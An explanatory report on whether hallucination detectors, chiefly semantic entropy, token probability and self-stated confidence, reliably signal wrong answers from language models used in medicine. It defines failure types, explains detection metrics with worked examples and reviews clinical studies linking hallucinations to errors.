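# Hallucination Detection as a Sign of Wrong Answers in Medical AI

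## What counts as a hallucination, a wrong answer and a detection signal?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a question or an instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and doctors, patients and medical students ask them medical questions. Some of the factual claims in their output are false or unsupported by the source they should be based on. Such claims are usually called hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a program or procedure that scores output for the risk that it contains them.

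If a detector picked out the wrong answers, a hospital could send those to a doctor for review and let the rest through. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes one method, semantic entropy, as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Whether it or any other detector can work as a safety gate depends on how often a flagged answer is wrong and how many wrong answers pass without a flag. Measuring either requires a definition of a wrong answer.

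A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, and then picks one, usually among the likelier. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that this procedure produces plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts, so a fluent and confident sentence can still be false.

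Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put this into mathematical form. A model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but an isolated fact, such as a private person's birthday, follows no pattern. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has finished only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though in correct English. Later training removes many such errors. But most of the popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that gives that answer, and developers tend to select for high scores.

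### Four kinds of failure

A factual error contradicts established medical knowledge. For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, so a model that names KRAS G12D as the target has made a factual error. Anyone can confirm this with a pharmacology reference.

A faithfulness error contradicts or goes beyond a particular source, such as a patient's record. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks hospital discharge summaries. In one example, the record lists aspirin 81 mg, but the summary changes it to 325 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so checking a textbook wouldn't expose the mistake. In another, the summary includes an appendectomy that the patient never had. The record doesn't mention the operation or contradict the summary, and the system has a separate grade for such unsupported claims. A note can also be faithful but false,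 as when it repeats a dose that the patient misremembered.

An omission is clinically needed content that the answer leaves out, such as a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned but the consultation note doesn't include. Every sentence in that note may still be true. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 had drafted from consultation transcripts. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, compared with 16.7% of omissions), but there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). A detector that only scores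 the sentences in a note can't flag an omission, because the missing content has no sentence to score.

A wrong answer is a final answer that doesn't match the answer key or that an expert marks incorrect, regardless of the reasoning given with it. For example, a model gives a wrong answer if an exam question describes a man with sudden, tearing chest pain and it chooses heart attack when the correct answer is aortic dissection.

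### Competing definitions of hallucination

Researchers disagree about which failures count as hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as confident incorrectness. Others use the word for faulty reasoning or for output that merely sounds unsure. The labels for subtypes also overlap. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), some papers divide errors into factuality and faithfulness errors, while others make much the same distinction between "extrinsic" errors, which conflict with outside knowledge, and "intrinsic" errors, which conflict with the text the user supplied.

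The best-known definition in medicine is broad. Kim, Jeong and colleagues first defined a hallucination, in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, as any instance of misleading medical content from a model. The later version of their paper, *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), counts output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, if the fault could alter a clinical decision. This definition excludes trivial errors and covers faulty logic even when each separate fact is correct.

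*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a much narrower category, confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random choices. The sotorasib question is the paper's own example. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D. A model that answered G12D every time would be just as wrong, and just as dangerous to a patient, but it would not be confabulating. The paper explicitly excludes consistent errors learned from bad training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

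The gap between the two definitions is probably wide in practice. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, physicians audited the hallucinations that remained in tests of 11 models. They attributed 64 to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning and the rest to missing knowledge. Some of those failures may vary between attempts, but semantic entropy isn't designed to find the systematic ones. Farquhar and colleagues still score their method on whether it predicts incorrect answers of every sort, including consistent errors, so their published figures apply to wrong answers even though the theory behind the method covers only some of them.

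In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to state their "reference world", meaning the facts they check the output against, and how they handle conflicting sources. The reference world is pharmacology for the sotorasib answer and one patient's record for the aspirin dose.

### What graders compare an answer with

The reference world changes from one medical use to the next, and with it the meaning of "wrong".

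An answer to an exam-style question is wrong if it doesn't match the answer key. Multiple-choice answers can be marked mechanically, but free-text answers need a judgement of whether two phrasings agree. Fixed reference answers can also be misleading. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, describe a question about a launch date where their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. Under most keys, "I don't know" also counts as incorrect, although it asserts nothing false.

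For drafted clinical notes, the standard is the consultation or the patient's record. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, two clinicians compared each sentence of a note with the consultation transcript and labelled the sentence a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience resolved disagreements. Ye and colleagues check discharge summaries against the electronic health record.

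Hallucination is harder to define in image reading because the source is a scan, which does not come with its findings written out. In practice, graders rely on a radiologist's reading or report. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that the field has no universally accepted definition of hallucination, and that some publications contradict one another. Reported rates can vary greatly with the task and the standard used. Ye and colleagues cite work on radiology reports in which about 40% of generated sentences may contain hallucinations, against the 1.47% in GPT-4's consultation notes, and they warn that such rates are not directly comparable.

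A chatbot for patients has no record to check its answers against, so graders use clinical guidelines. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a study of questions about a hip joint disease, defined a hallucination as a factual claim that the chosen guidelines and consensus statements contradicted or did not support. It graded safety separately on a scale from 0 to 3, where a minor omission scored 1 and only answers scoring 2 or 3 counted as unsafe.

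An invented but believable detail that would be a hallucination in a real patient's notes can be useful in a teaching case. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a model used a script to answer questions about simulated patients. When a question went beyond the script and the model made something up, the graders, an intensive care trainee and a medical education consultant, objected only if the invention was medically implausible.

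### Reading a flag

A detection signal is the score a detector gives each answer or statement. The score may be based on variation between repeated answers, on reference texts or on the model's internal activity. Someone then picks a threshold, and any answer or statement that scores past it is flagged. The measures for judging these flags come from medical testing, with a wrong answer treated as the disease and a flag as a positive test.

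In a made-up example, a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 20 wrong, and a detector flags 32 of the answers.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of right answers that it does not flag (64 of 80, or 80%). Positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. It is 50% here (16 of 32), even though sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Of the 68 unflagged answers, 4 (about 6%) are wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in this case because the detector classifies 80 of the 100 answers correctly, the same number as a detector that never flags anything.

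Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish measures that start from the outcome from those that start from the prediction. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from answers already known to be wrong or right, which a doctor doesn't know when the flag appears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, so it applies directly to a doctor reading a flagged answer. It also depends on how often the model errs.

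Instead of these, many studies report a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, 20 wrong and 80 right answers form 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean the wrong answer scores higher in 1,360 of them.

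What a flag means depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. Suppose the threshold in the invented example is lowered until the detector catches 19 of the 20 wrong answers, but also flags 40 of the 80 right ones. Sensitivity rises to 95%, but positive predictive value drops to 19 in 59, or 32%. The AUROC stays the same because the scores have not changed. Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model useful, and give a real example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a validation study of 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 164 had benign tumours. Clinicians accept that many false alarms because a missed cancer is so much worse than unnecessary surgery.

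Calibration measures whether scores meant as probabilities match actual error rates. For example, if a detector is well calibrated, about 30% of the answers to which it assigns a 30% chance of error are wrong. A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, since dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the probabilities far too low. The ovarian model ranked patients well but underestimated their risk, and the validation group had 23% more cancers than the model had predicted. A well-calibrated detector may also fail to rank answers usefully. If it assigned a 20% chance of error to each of the 100 invented answers, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell any of them apart.

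A single score is easiest to interpret when it is a calibrated probability of error, but reducing it to a flag discards that number. With a threshold of 30%, answers at 31% and 95% are both flagged, and the positive predictive value is an average over all flagged answers. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers rather than the probability of error. Its raw value can be interpreted as a chance of being wrong only after someone has compared it with known errors in the setting where the detector will run.

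## Does a hallucination in an answer mean that the answer is wrong?

An answer may contain a hallucination and still reach the right conclusion, or reach the wrong conclusion from statements that are all true. Even a detector that found every hallucination could therefore flag right answers and miss wrong ones. Researchers can measure how often these mismatches occur without a detector by having doctors judge the explanation and the conclusion separately. They need separate judgments because a wrong conclusion stated as fact is itself a false statement, and if it counted as a hallucination, every wrong answer would contain one by definition.

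In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 exam questions that asked for a diagnosis, with the answer options removed. They told it to reason as clinicians do, for example by listing the possible diagnoses and then narrowing them down. Of the 100 explanations they examined, 65% of those for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers contained false logic. False logic therefore had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 82% as a test for wrong answers.

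GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions correctly with the best of these prompts. At that rate, 100 answers would divide roughly like this:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False logic in the explanation | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| No false logic | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

About half of the answers with false logic would be wrong, compared with about 11% of those without it and 22% of all answers. False logic is a warning sign, but rejecting every answer that contained it would throw out about as many right answers as wrong ones. These figures come from a small sample and an old model. Other studies have found both stronger and weaker links, partly because they counted different things as hallucinations.

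### Hallucinated and wrong

Morreel, Verhoeven and colleagues (2024), in *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, gave six chatbots the multiple-choice exam that medical students at the University of Antwerp have to pass. One question asked for the approximate risk that a 40-year-old woman will have a child with Down syndrome. The options were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and the correct answer was 1%. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, chose 10% and explained that the risk was "approximately 1 in 100 or 10%". The first figure was right, but the false conversion matched a wrong option. Google's chatbot Bard also gave the risk as 1 in 100, but equated that with 3% and chose that option. A reader could catch either mistake without medical knowledge.

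The order of the text suggests that the bad arithmetic did not cause the wrong choice. ChatGPT and Bard both named their option in the first sentence and explained it afterwards, so "10%" was already in the text when ChatGPT produced the conversion. The false equation was still a good sign that something was wrong, but it may only have reconciled a choice already made with a figure the model had learned correctly.

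The Antwerp study can't show how often answers with hallucinations are wrong, because the researchers looked for hallucinations only among incorrect answers. They didn't count correct answers with false explanations. They reported hallucinations in 7% of the answers from Bing, Microsoft's chatbot, or about 7 of 95. Bing failed to answer 23 questions correctly, so the researchers recognised no hallucination in roughly two thirds of its failures.

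In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with newer models. In October 2025 they gave anaesthesiology exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Any number of the options could be correct, and two examiners checked a response for hallucinations only if the model had misjudged at least one option. Of the 1,276 responses to the two exams analysed this way, they labelled 207 as hallucinations, meaning that the model had apparently understood the question but gave false, invented or unsupported medical information. They labelled another 273 as "confusion", meaning that the model had misread ambiguous or complex wording but its reasoning was otherwise medically coherent.

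By that count, 57% of the faulty responses contained no hallucination. The division between faulty responses with and without hallucinations is probably imprecise, since the examiners made each decision together and nobody measured how often they would have disagreed working separately. The study provides no breakdown for the "Right answers" column of the table above because the examiners did not check the fully correct responses for false statements.

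### Hallucinated but right

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, counted how often GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images, gave right answers with false reasoning. They tested it on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It chose the right option in 81.6% of them, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. The researchers prompted it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. Physicians graded each of the three parts using the journal's explanation.

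In 35.5% of the correctly answered quizzes, at least one part of GPT-4V's explanation was flawed. The image description was flawed most often (27.2%), followed by the reasoning (12.4%) and the recalled knowledge (8.9%). In one quiz, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease. The 35.5% includes parts that the physicians graded "partially correct", sometimes for minor omissions, so a smaller share of the correct answers had explanations containing a serious falsehood.

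The number of flaws found also depended on who was grading. When a second group of physicians graded the internal medicine quizzes, their agreement with the original grades on the image descriptions was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more quizzes correctly themselves also tended to find more flaws. A less knowledgeable reader would presumably have judged more of the explanations to be free of flaws.

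In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, health professionals compared GPT-4V's explanations of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam with explanations by experts. When GPT-4V had answered correctly, 19 votes went to the expert, 15 to GPT-4V and 61 to neither in particular. When it had answered incorrectly, 47 votes went to the expert and none to GPT-4V. An explanation that argues for the wrong option is at a disadvantage once the reader knows the right one, so this apparently much tighter link doesn't show that readers could have picked out the wrong answers from the explanations alone.

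Newer models can give right answers with entirely invented explanations. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six standard sets of questions about images and videos, three of them medical. They then repeated the questions without the images and without telling the models that anything was missing. The models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and the medical sets were among those where accuracy fell least. The models' explanations still described visual findings, and these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images.

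The paper calls these descriptions mirages and reserves "hallucination" for details that a model invents about input it did receive. Under this report's broader definition, a finding from an image that doesn't exist is a hallucination because no source supports it. The right answers must have come from the wording of the question, the frequency of each disease, or habits in how test-makers write the options. To test how much such clues can help, the researchers trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same set, it outscored every leading image model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

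Invented findings are more dangerous when the model has no list of answer options. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose electrocardiograms, skin photographs and other images that they never supplied. It often diagnosed urgent conditions, including heart attack and melanoma. It had no vignette or answer options, so it based these diagnoses only on the images it had invented.

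### Clean but wrong

Doctors make many of their diagnostic mistakes even when they have the relevant facts, and so do language models. One of the Antwerp questions asked when a pregnant patient who comes in during August should have her flu vaccine. Bing answered that she needed it now, overlooking that the vaccine is generally not yet available in Europe in August. A model can overlook a detail like the month, or omit an allergy, without inventing anything.

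An answer can be marked wrong even though its explanation is sound, because the question or the answer key is sometimes at fault. Morreel and colleagues reviewed the 23 questions that Bing failed and found that three were unclear and two did not match current medical literature.

In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined both hallucinations and diagnoses in individual responses. They collected 67 difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms from printed Chinese casebooks that were not available online. They ran seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on every case four times, producing 1,876 responses. Each response listed several possible diagnoses and named the most likely one. Physicians then compared the responses with the patient records and marked anything the model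 had made up, such as a symptom, test result or previous medication. They found hallucinations in 685 responses.

The researchers also calculated a correlation of r = -0.458 (p = 0.014) between the number of hallucinations and accuracy, the share of responses whose most likely diagnosis was right. Rounds with more hallucinations tended to have fewer correct diagnoses. The correlation is based on 28 data points, each of which is one model's total for one round of 67 cases. Squaring r gives 0.21, so differences in hallucination counts explain about a fifth of the variance in accuracy. The p-value is probably too low, because each model answered the same cases in all four rounds, so its results are not independent.

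More importantly, a correlation between totals doesn't show whether a hallucinated answer is wrong. Suppose model A gives 100 answers, gets 50 right and hallucinates in 20, while model B gives 100 answers, gets 25 right and hallucinates in 60. The model that hallucinates more is less accurate. But if 10 of A's 20 hallucinated answers are right and 15 of B's 60 are right, then half of A's answers and a quarter of B's are right, whether or not they contain a hallucination. A doctor using only one of these models would learn nothing about whether an answer is right from spotting a hallucination in it.

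Yang and colleagues tested whether hallucinations and errors occurred in the same responses, using the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Phi ranged from 0 to 0.128 across the seven models. It was statistically significant only for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.039), and with seven models tested, one result at that level could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the link within single responses was very weak or possibly absent.

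The published totals also set a minimum for the number of wrong answers without hallucinations. The accuracy rates imply that about 551 of the 1,876 responses ranked the right diagnosis first, which leaves 1,325 that did not. Even if all 685 responses with hallucinations were among those 1,325, at least 640 of the 1,191 responses without hallucinations, more than half, had the wrong top diagnosis.

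Responses that contained hallucinations could still be useful. Gemini 1.5 Pro hallucinated in 168 of 268 responses, but 143 of the 268 included the correct diagnosis or one close enough to guide a doctor towards it. Only 100 responses had no hallucinations, so at least 43 of the helpful ones contained a hallucination.

The causes of the errors help explain the weak link between hallucinations and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues attributed about 94% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors to ignored or misinterpreted clues in the record. The fabrications were often extra details that supported whichever diagnosis the model had given, and a model can add such details to a right diagnosis as easily as to a wrong one. Savage and colleagues found a much stronger link, with a phi of about 0.43 based on the estimated table for their study, but they had counted false logic, which is a fault in the argument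 itself. This difference in the kind of hallucination is a likely reason for the gap, though the studies also differ in other ways, including the difficulty of the cases.

### Totals that seem to show more than they do

Other studies report high hallucination rates alongside low accuracy or high plausibility scores, but these figures do not by themselves establish a link. For example, *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on diagnosing 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images. Each model assessed every image twice, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. Two radiologists recorded a hallucination if the model reported a finding that was not in the image, or misidentified the type of scan or the body part.

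Of the 2,520 assessments, 1,875 (74.4%) contained a hallucination and only 436 (17.3%) gave the right diagnosis. At least 1,439 (77%) of the hallucinated assessments were therefore wrong, since at most 436 can have been right. A positive predictive value of 77% would be impressive if most of the assessments had been right, but 83% were wrong, so picking assessments at random would have found errors more often than that. The totals also allow for every hallucinated assessment to have been wrong. Only a count of right and wrong diagnoses among the hallucinated assessments could show the actual proportion.

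Checking for hallucinations misses some wrong diagnoses. There were 2,084 wrong diagnoses but only 1,875 assessments with hallucinations, so at least 209 of the 645 assessments without hallucinations, or about a third, had a wrong diagnosis.

Adding the patient's details raised the number of right diagnoses from 134 to 302 of 1,260 and cut the number of hallucinated assessments from 1,026 to 849. This seems to link hallucinations with wrong diagnoses, but the researchers found that models given these details often relied on them more than on the image. Some of the new right diagnoses may have come from the patient's symptoms, with an invented finding attached. The explanations would have done little to reveal these cases, because they usually fitted the stated diagnosis whether or not the finding was in the image. For Gemini 2.0, the radiologists judged the described findings plausible for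 its diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases.

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) gave passages from medical textbooks to Llama 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and had it generate a question and an answer from each. Medically trained annotators checked the 5,543 pairs against the passages and found hallucinations in 19.7%, while 98.8% of the responses received the highest score for plausibility.

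The "plausibility" score rated how relevant each question and answer were to general medical practice. A pair about treating a common infection could get the top score even if the answer named the wrong drug. Only 67 pairs scored below the maximum, so at least 1,023 of the 1,090 hallucinated pairs received the top score. A high relevance rating therefore doesn't rule out hallucination, but the study didn't test whether false answers sounded as convincing as true ones.

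The study also did not measure correctness separately. Its definition of hallucination includes any inaccurate or irrelevant output, so every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. In a second experiment, clinicians rated answers from eight models, and the models that hallucinated less tended to get higher usefulness ratings (a rank correlation of -0.71, p = 0.058). This correlation, like the one of -0.458 in the gastrointestinal study, compares models, not individual answers.

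A study can define hallucination so that every hallucination is a wrong answer. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested 25 models with a system that looked up each question on a radiology reference site. They defined a hallucination as an incorrect answer given despite relevant reference material. GPT-5 answered 12 of the 104 questions incorrectly, but only 3 of those answers counted as hallucinations, because the system had not found fully relevant material for the other 9. GPT-5 also answered 47 questions correctly without fully relevant material, presumably from what it had learned in training.

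### When the link is tight and when it is loose

An answer is always wrong when the hallucinated statement is the answer itself. If a doctor asks for a dose and the model gives a false one, the response has no separate conclusion that could still be right. Similarly, in the radiology study, ChatGPT-4o reported a compression fracture on a CT scan of a normal spine. A drafted clinical note or discharge summary has no single final answer, so each false statement in it is an error, though not always one that matters to the patient.

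A hallucination is a strong sign of a wrong answer when the conclusion depends on the false statement. If a model recommends penicillin because it claims the patient has no allergies, but the record lists a penicillin allergy, the recommendation is wrong too. A hallucination is a weaker sign when other evidence supports the same conclusion. A model that invents a fever in a patient with obvious appendicitis has made a faithfulness error, but its diagnosis is still correct.

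A hallucination in a side remark or reference is an even weaker sign that the answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, counts fabricated citations as hallucinations, along with inaccurate medication information and unsupported treatment advice. A fabricated citation is a good reason to distrust the source of a claim, but the claim itself may be correct. Even if it is, the citation is a problem for a medical student who copies it.

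Explanations given after the answer are the hardest to interpret because they may not have influenced it. Savage and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy barely changed with the style of reasoning they requested, staying between 72% and 78%. One possible reason they give is that GPT-4 reached its diagnosis in some other way and then wrote up the reasoning in the requested format. If so, a false step in the written reasoning may not have affected the diagnosis, and flawless reasoning is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. A reader can still check whether the conclusion follows without the false statement. If it doesn't, the explanation no longer supports the answer, though the answer may still be right.

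## How do detectors produce their signals?

The physicians in these studies found errors by comparing the output with an answer key, a patient record or a scan. In routine use nobody has the right answer yet, so a detector measures something that tends to accompany errors, such as disagreement between repeated answers to the same question. This sign can also appear with right answers or be missing from wrong ones.

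A detector's access to the model determines what it can measure. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors and sorted them by access. Black-box detectors use only the text the model returns, so they work with any chatbot. Grey-box detectors also use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. White-box detectors read the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. In practice, a hospital can run a white-box detector only on an open model, whose files anyone can download.

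### Token probability and perplexity

A model computes a probability for every token it produces, so this signal requires no extra computation. On a multiple-choice question, the detector can use the probability of the answer letter. If a model picks B with a probability of 0.55, the remaining 0.45 is spread across other tokens, usually mostly the other letters. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on questions from medical licensing exams.

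A free-text answer has no single token that stands for the whole. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the sentence gets longer even if every token is likely. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i, given the question and the tokens before it. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36, its logarithm is −1.02, the average is −0.34 and the perplexity is about 1.41. The lowest perplexity is 1, when every token has a probability of 1. Some papers, including *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), use "perplexity" for the average before the exponential, but both versions rank answers in the same order.

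Averaging over tokens can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. In a 20-token sentence about a drug, for example, the number for the dose might have a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.98. The sentence's perplexity would be about 1.1, roughly the same as if every token had a probability of 0.9. Perplexity therefore doesn't distinguish these two cases, even though only the first contains a doubtful dose.

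A low probability can also be harmless. In an example from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a model began a reasoning step with the word "At", which had a probability of only 0.252, possibly because several other openings would have worked equally well. A false claim can have a high probability if it appears often in the training text. Token probability measures how predictable the wording was for that model, rather than whether the claim is true.

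Not every company provides these probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not return the probabilities when the study began in 2024. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two workarounds. One is to generate the answer many times and count how often each continuation appears. The other is to have a separate open model compute the probabilities for the answer. This takes less computation, but it measures how predictable the text is to the open model rather than to the model that wrote it.

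### Stated confidence

One signal is the model's own stated confidence, which any user can ask for. Bentegeac and colleagues had each model give its answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Li and colleagues used a separate query, in which they showed the model the question and its own answer and told it to respond only with a number between 0.0 and 1.0. This took one extra call, and the reply averaged about three tokens.

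The model generates its stated confidence in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process makes the number reflect how often the model is wrong. The nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested mostly stated a confidence above 80, in multiples of 5, whether their answers were right or wrong.

Some methods get a finer score by asking for a verdict and measuring its probability. In the self-evaluation method that Li and colleagues included, the model judges whether its own answer is true or false, and the score is the probability of "false". Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with P(True), a more elaborate form of self-evaluation that lists several of the model's own sampled answers, then asks whether the main one is true. The prompt can include up to 20 solved examples. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so they asked it ten times and used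 the share of "yes" replies. With any of these methods, a model that has learned a false fact is likely to endorse it.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, a three-step method for handling differences in wording that distort token probabilities without changing an answer's meaning. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method further in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

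The first is to sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so repeated answers would be nearly identical whether they were right or wrong. They also generated one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's actual answer, and marked it right or wrong.

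The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two sentences that both define pre-eclampsia as high blood pressure and protein in the urine after 20 weeks of pregnancy. They differ only in word order, so they form one group. Entailment in one direction isn't enough. "The patient has bacterial pneumonia" entails "the patient has pneumonia", but the reverse is not true, so these answers go into separate groups.

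These judgements come from either a small language model trained to recognise entailment or a general one such as GPT-3.5. The model also takes the question into account, because a one-word answer such as "Paris" entails nothing by itself. To save time, the procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

The last step is to calculate the entropy from p, the share of the answers in each group:

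H = −Σ p ln p

For example, a model answers the question about which mutant KRAS protein sotorasib targets ten times. It gives G12C six times, G12D three times and G12V once. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers are G12D, there is one group with p = 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible entropy, even though every answer is wrong. If all ten answers have different meanings, H reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would turn 0.90 into 0.39.

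The formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which answer each group contains. If the model had given G12D six times and G12C three times, the entropy would still be 0.90, but the most common answer would be wrong. Semantic entropy therefore measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning.

Ten samples can also understate how much a model's answers vary. If a model gives one meaning 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten samples have the first meaning, which gives an entropy of 0. The next possible value is 0.33, for a nine-to-one split.

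#### The discrete version

The calculation above is the discrete version of semantic entropy, which counts the answers in each group. The standard version instead adds up the length-adjusted probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The discrete version needs no token probabilities or other access to the model's internals, so it works with closed models. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the standard version, and Penny-Dimri and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for the ten-sample method on GPT-5.2, a newer closed model.

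Both versions depend on correct grouping, which is difficult in medicine. Penny-Dimri and colleagues had three specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology check the groups for 105 exam questions. The software had grouped every answer correctly for only 30% of the questions. Splitting two phrasings of one diagnosis raises the entropy even though the answers agree, while merging two different diagnoses hides a disagreement. Even with these mistakes, the number of groups helped to separate right from wrong answers.

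#### Longer answers and cheaper comparisons

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single claim. Two paragraphs about the same patient may differ only in whether they start with the medication or the family history. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a longer procedure for GPT-4's biographies of little-known people. A model listed the factual claims in each biography and, for each claim, wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. For each question, the researchers calculated the entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions.

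Each one-paragraph biography contained about seven claims. The method therefore needed about 140 extra calls per biography, not counting entailment checks: one to list the claims, two per claim to write the questions and 18 per claim to answer them. The generated questions sometimes didn't address the main point of the claim, and Farquhar and colleagues identified question writing as the main source of errors.

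Other detectors compare sampled answers without calculating entropy. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples support or contradict the main answer. Lexical similarity only measures how many words the answers share, which is risky in medicine because answers with opposite meanings can share nearly all their words, as in "the patient has a penicillin allergy" and "the patient has no penicillin allergy".

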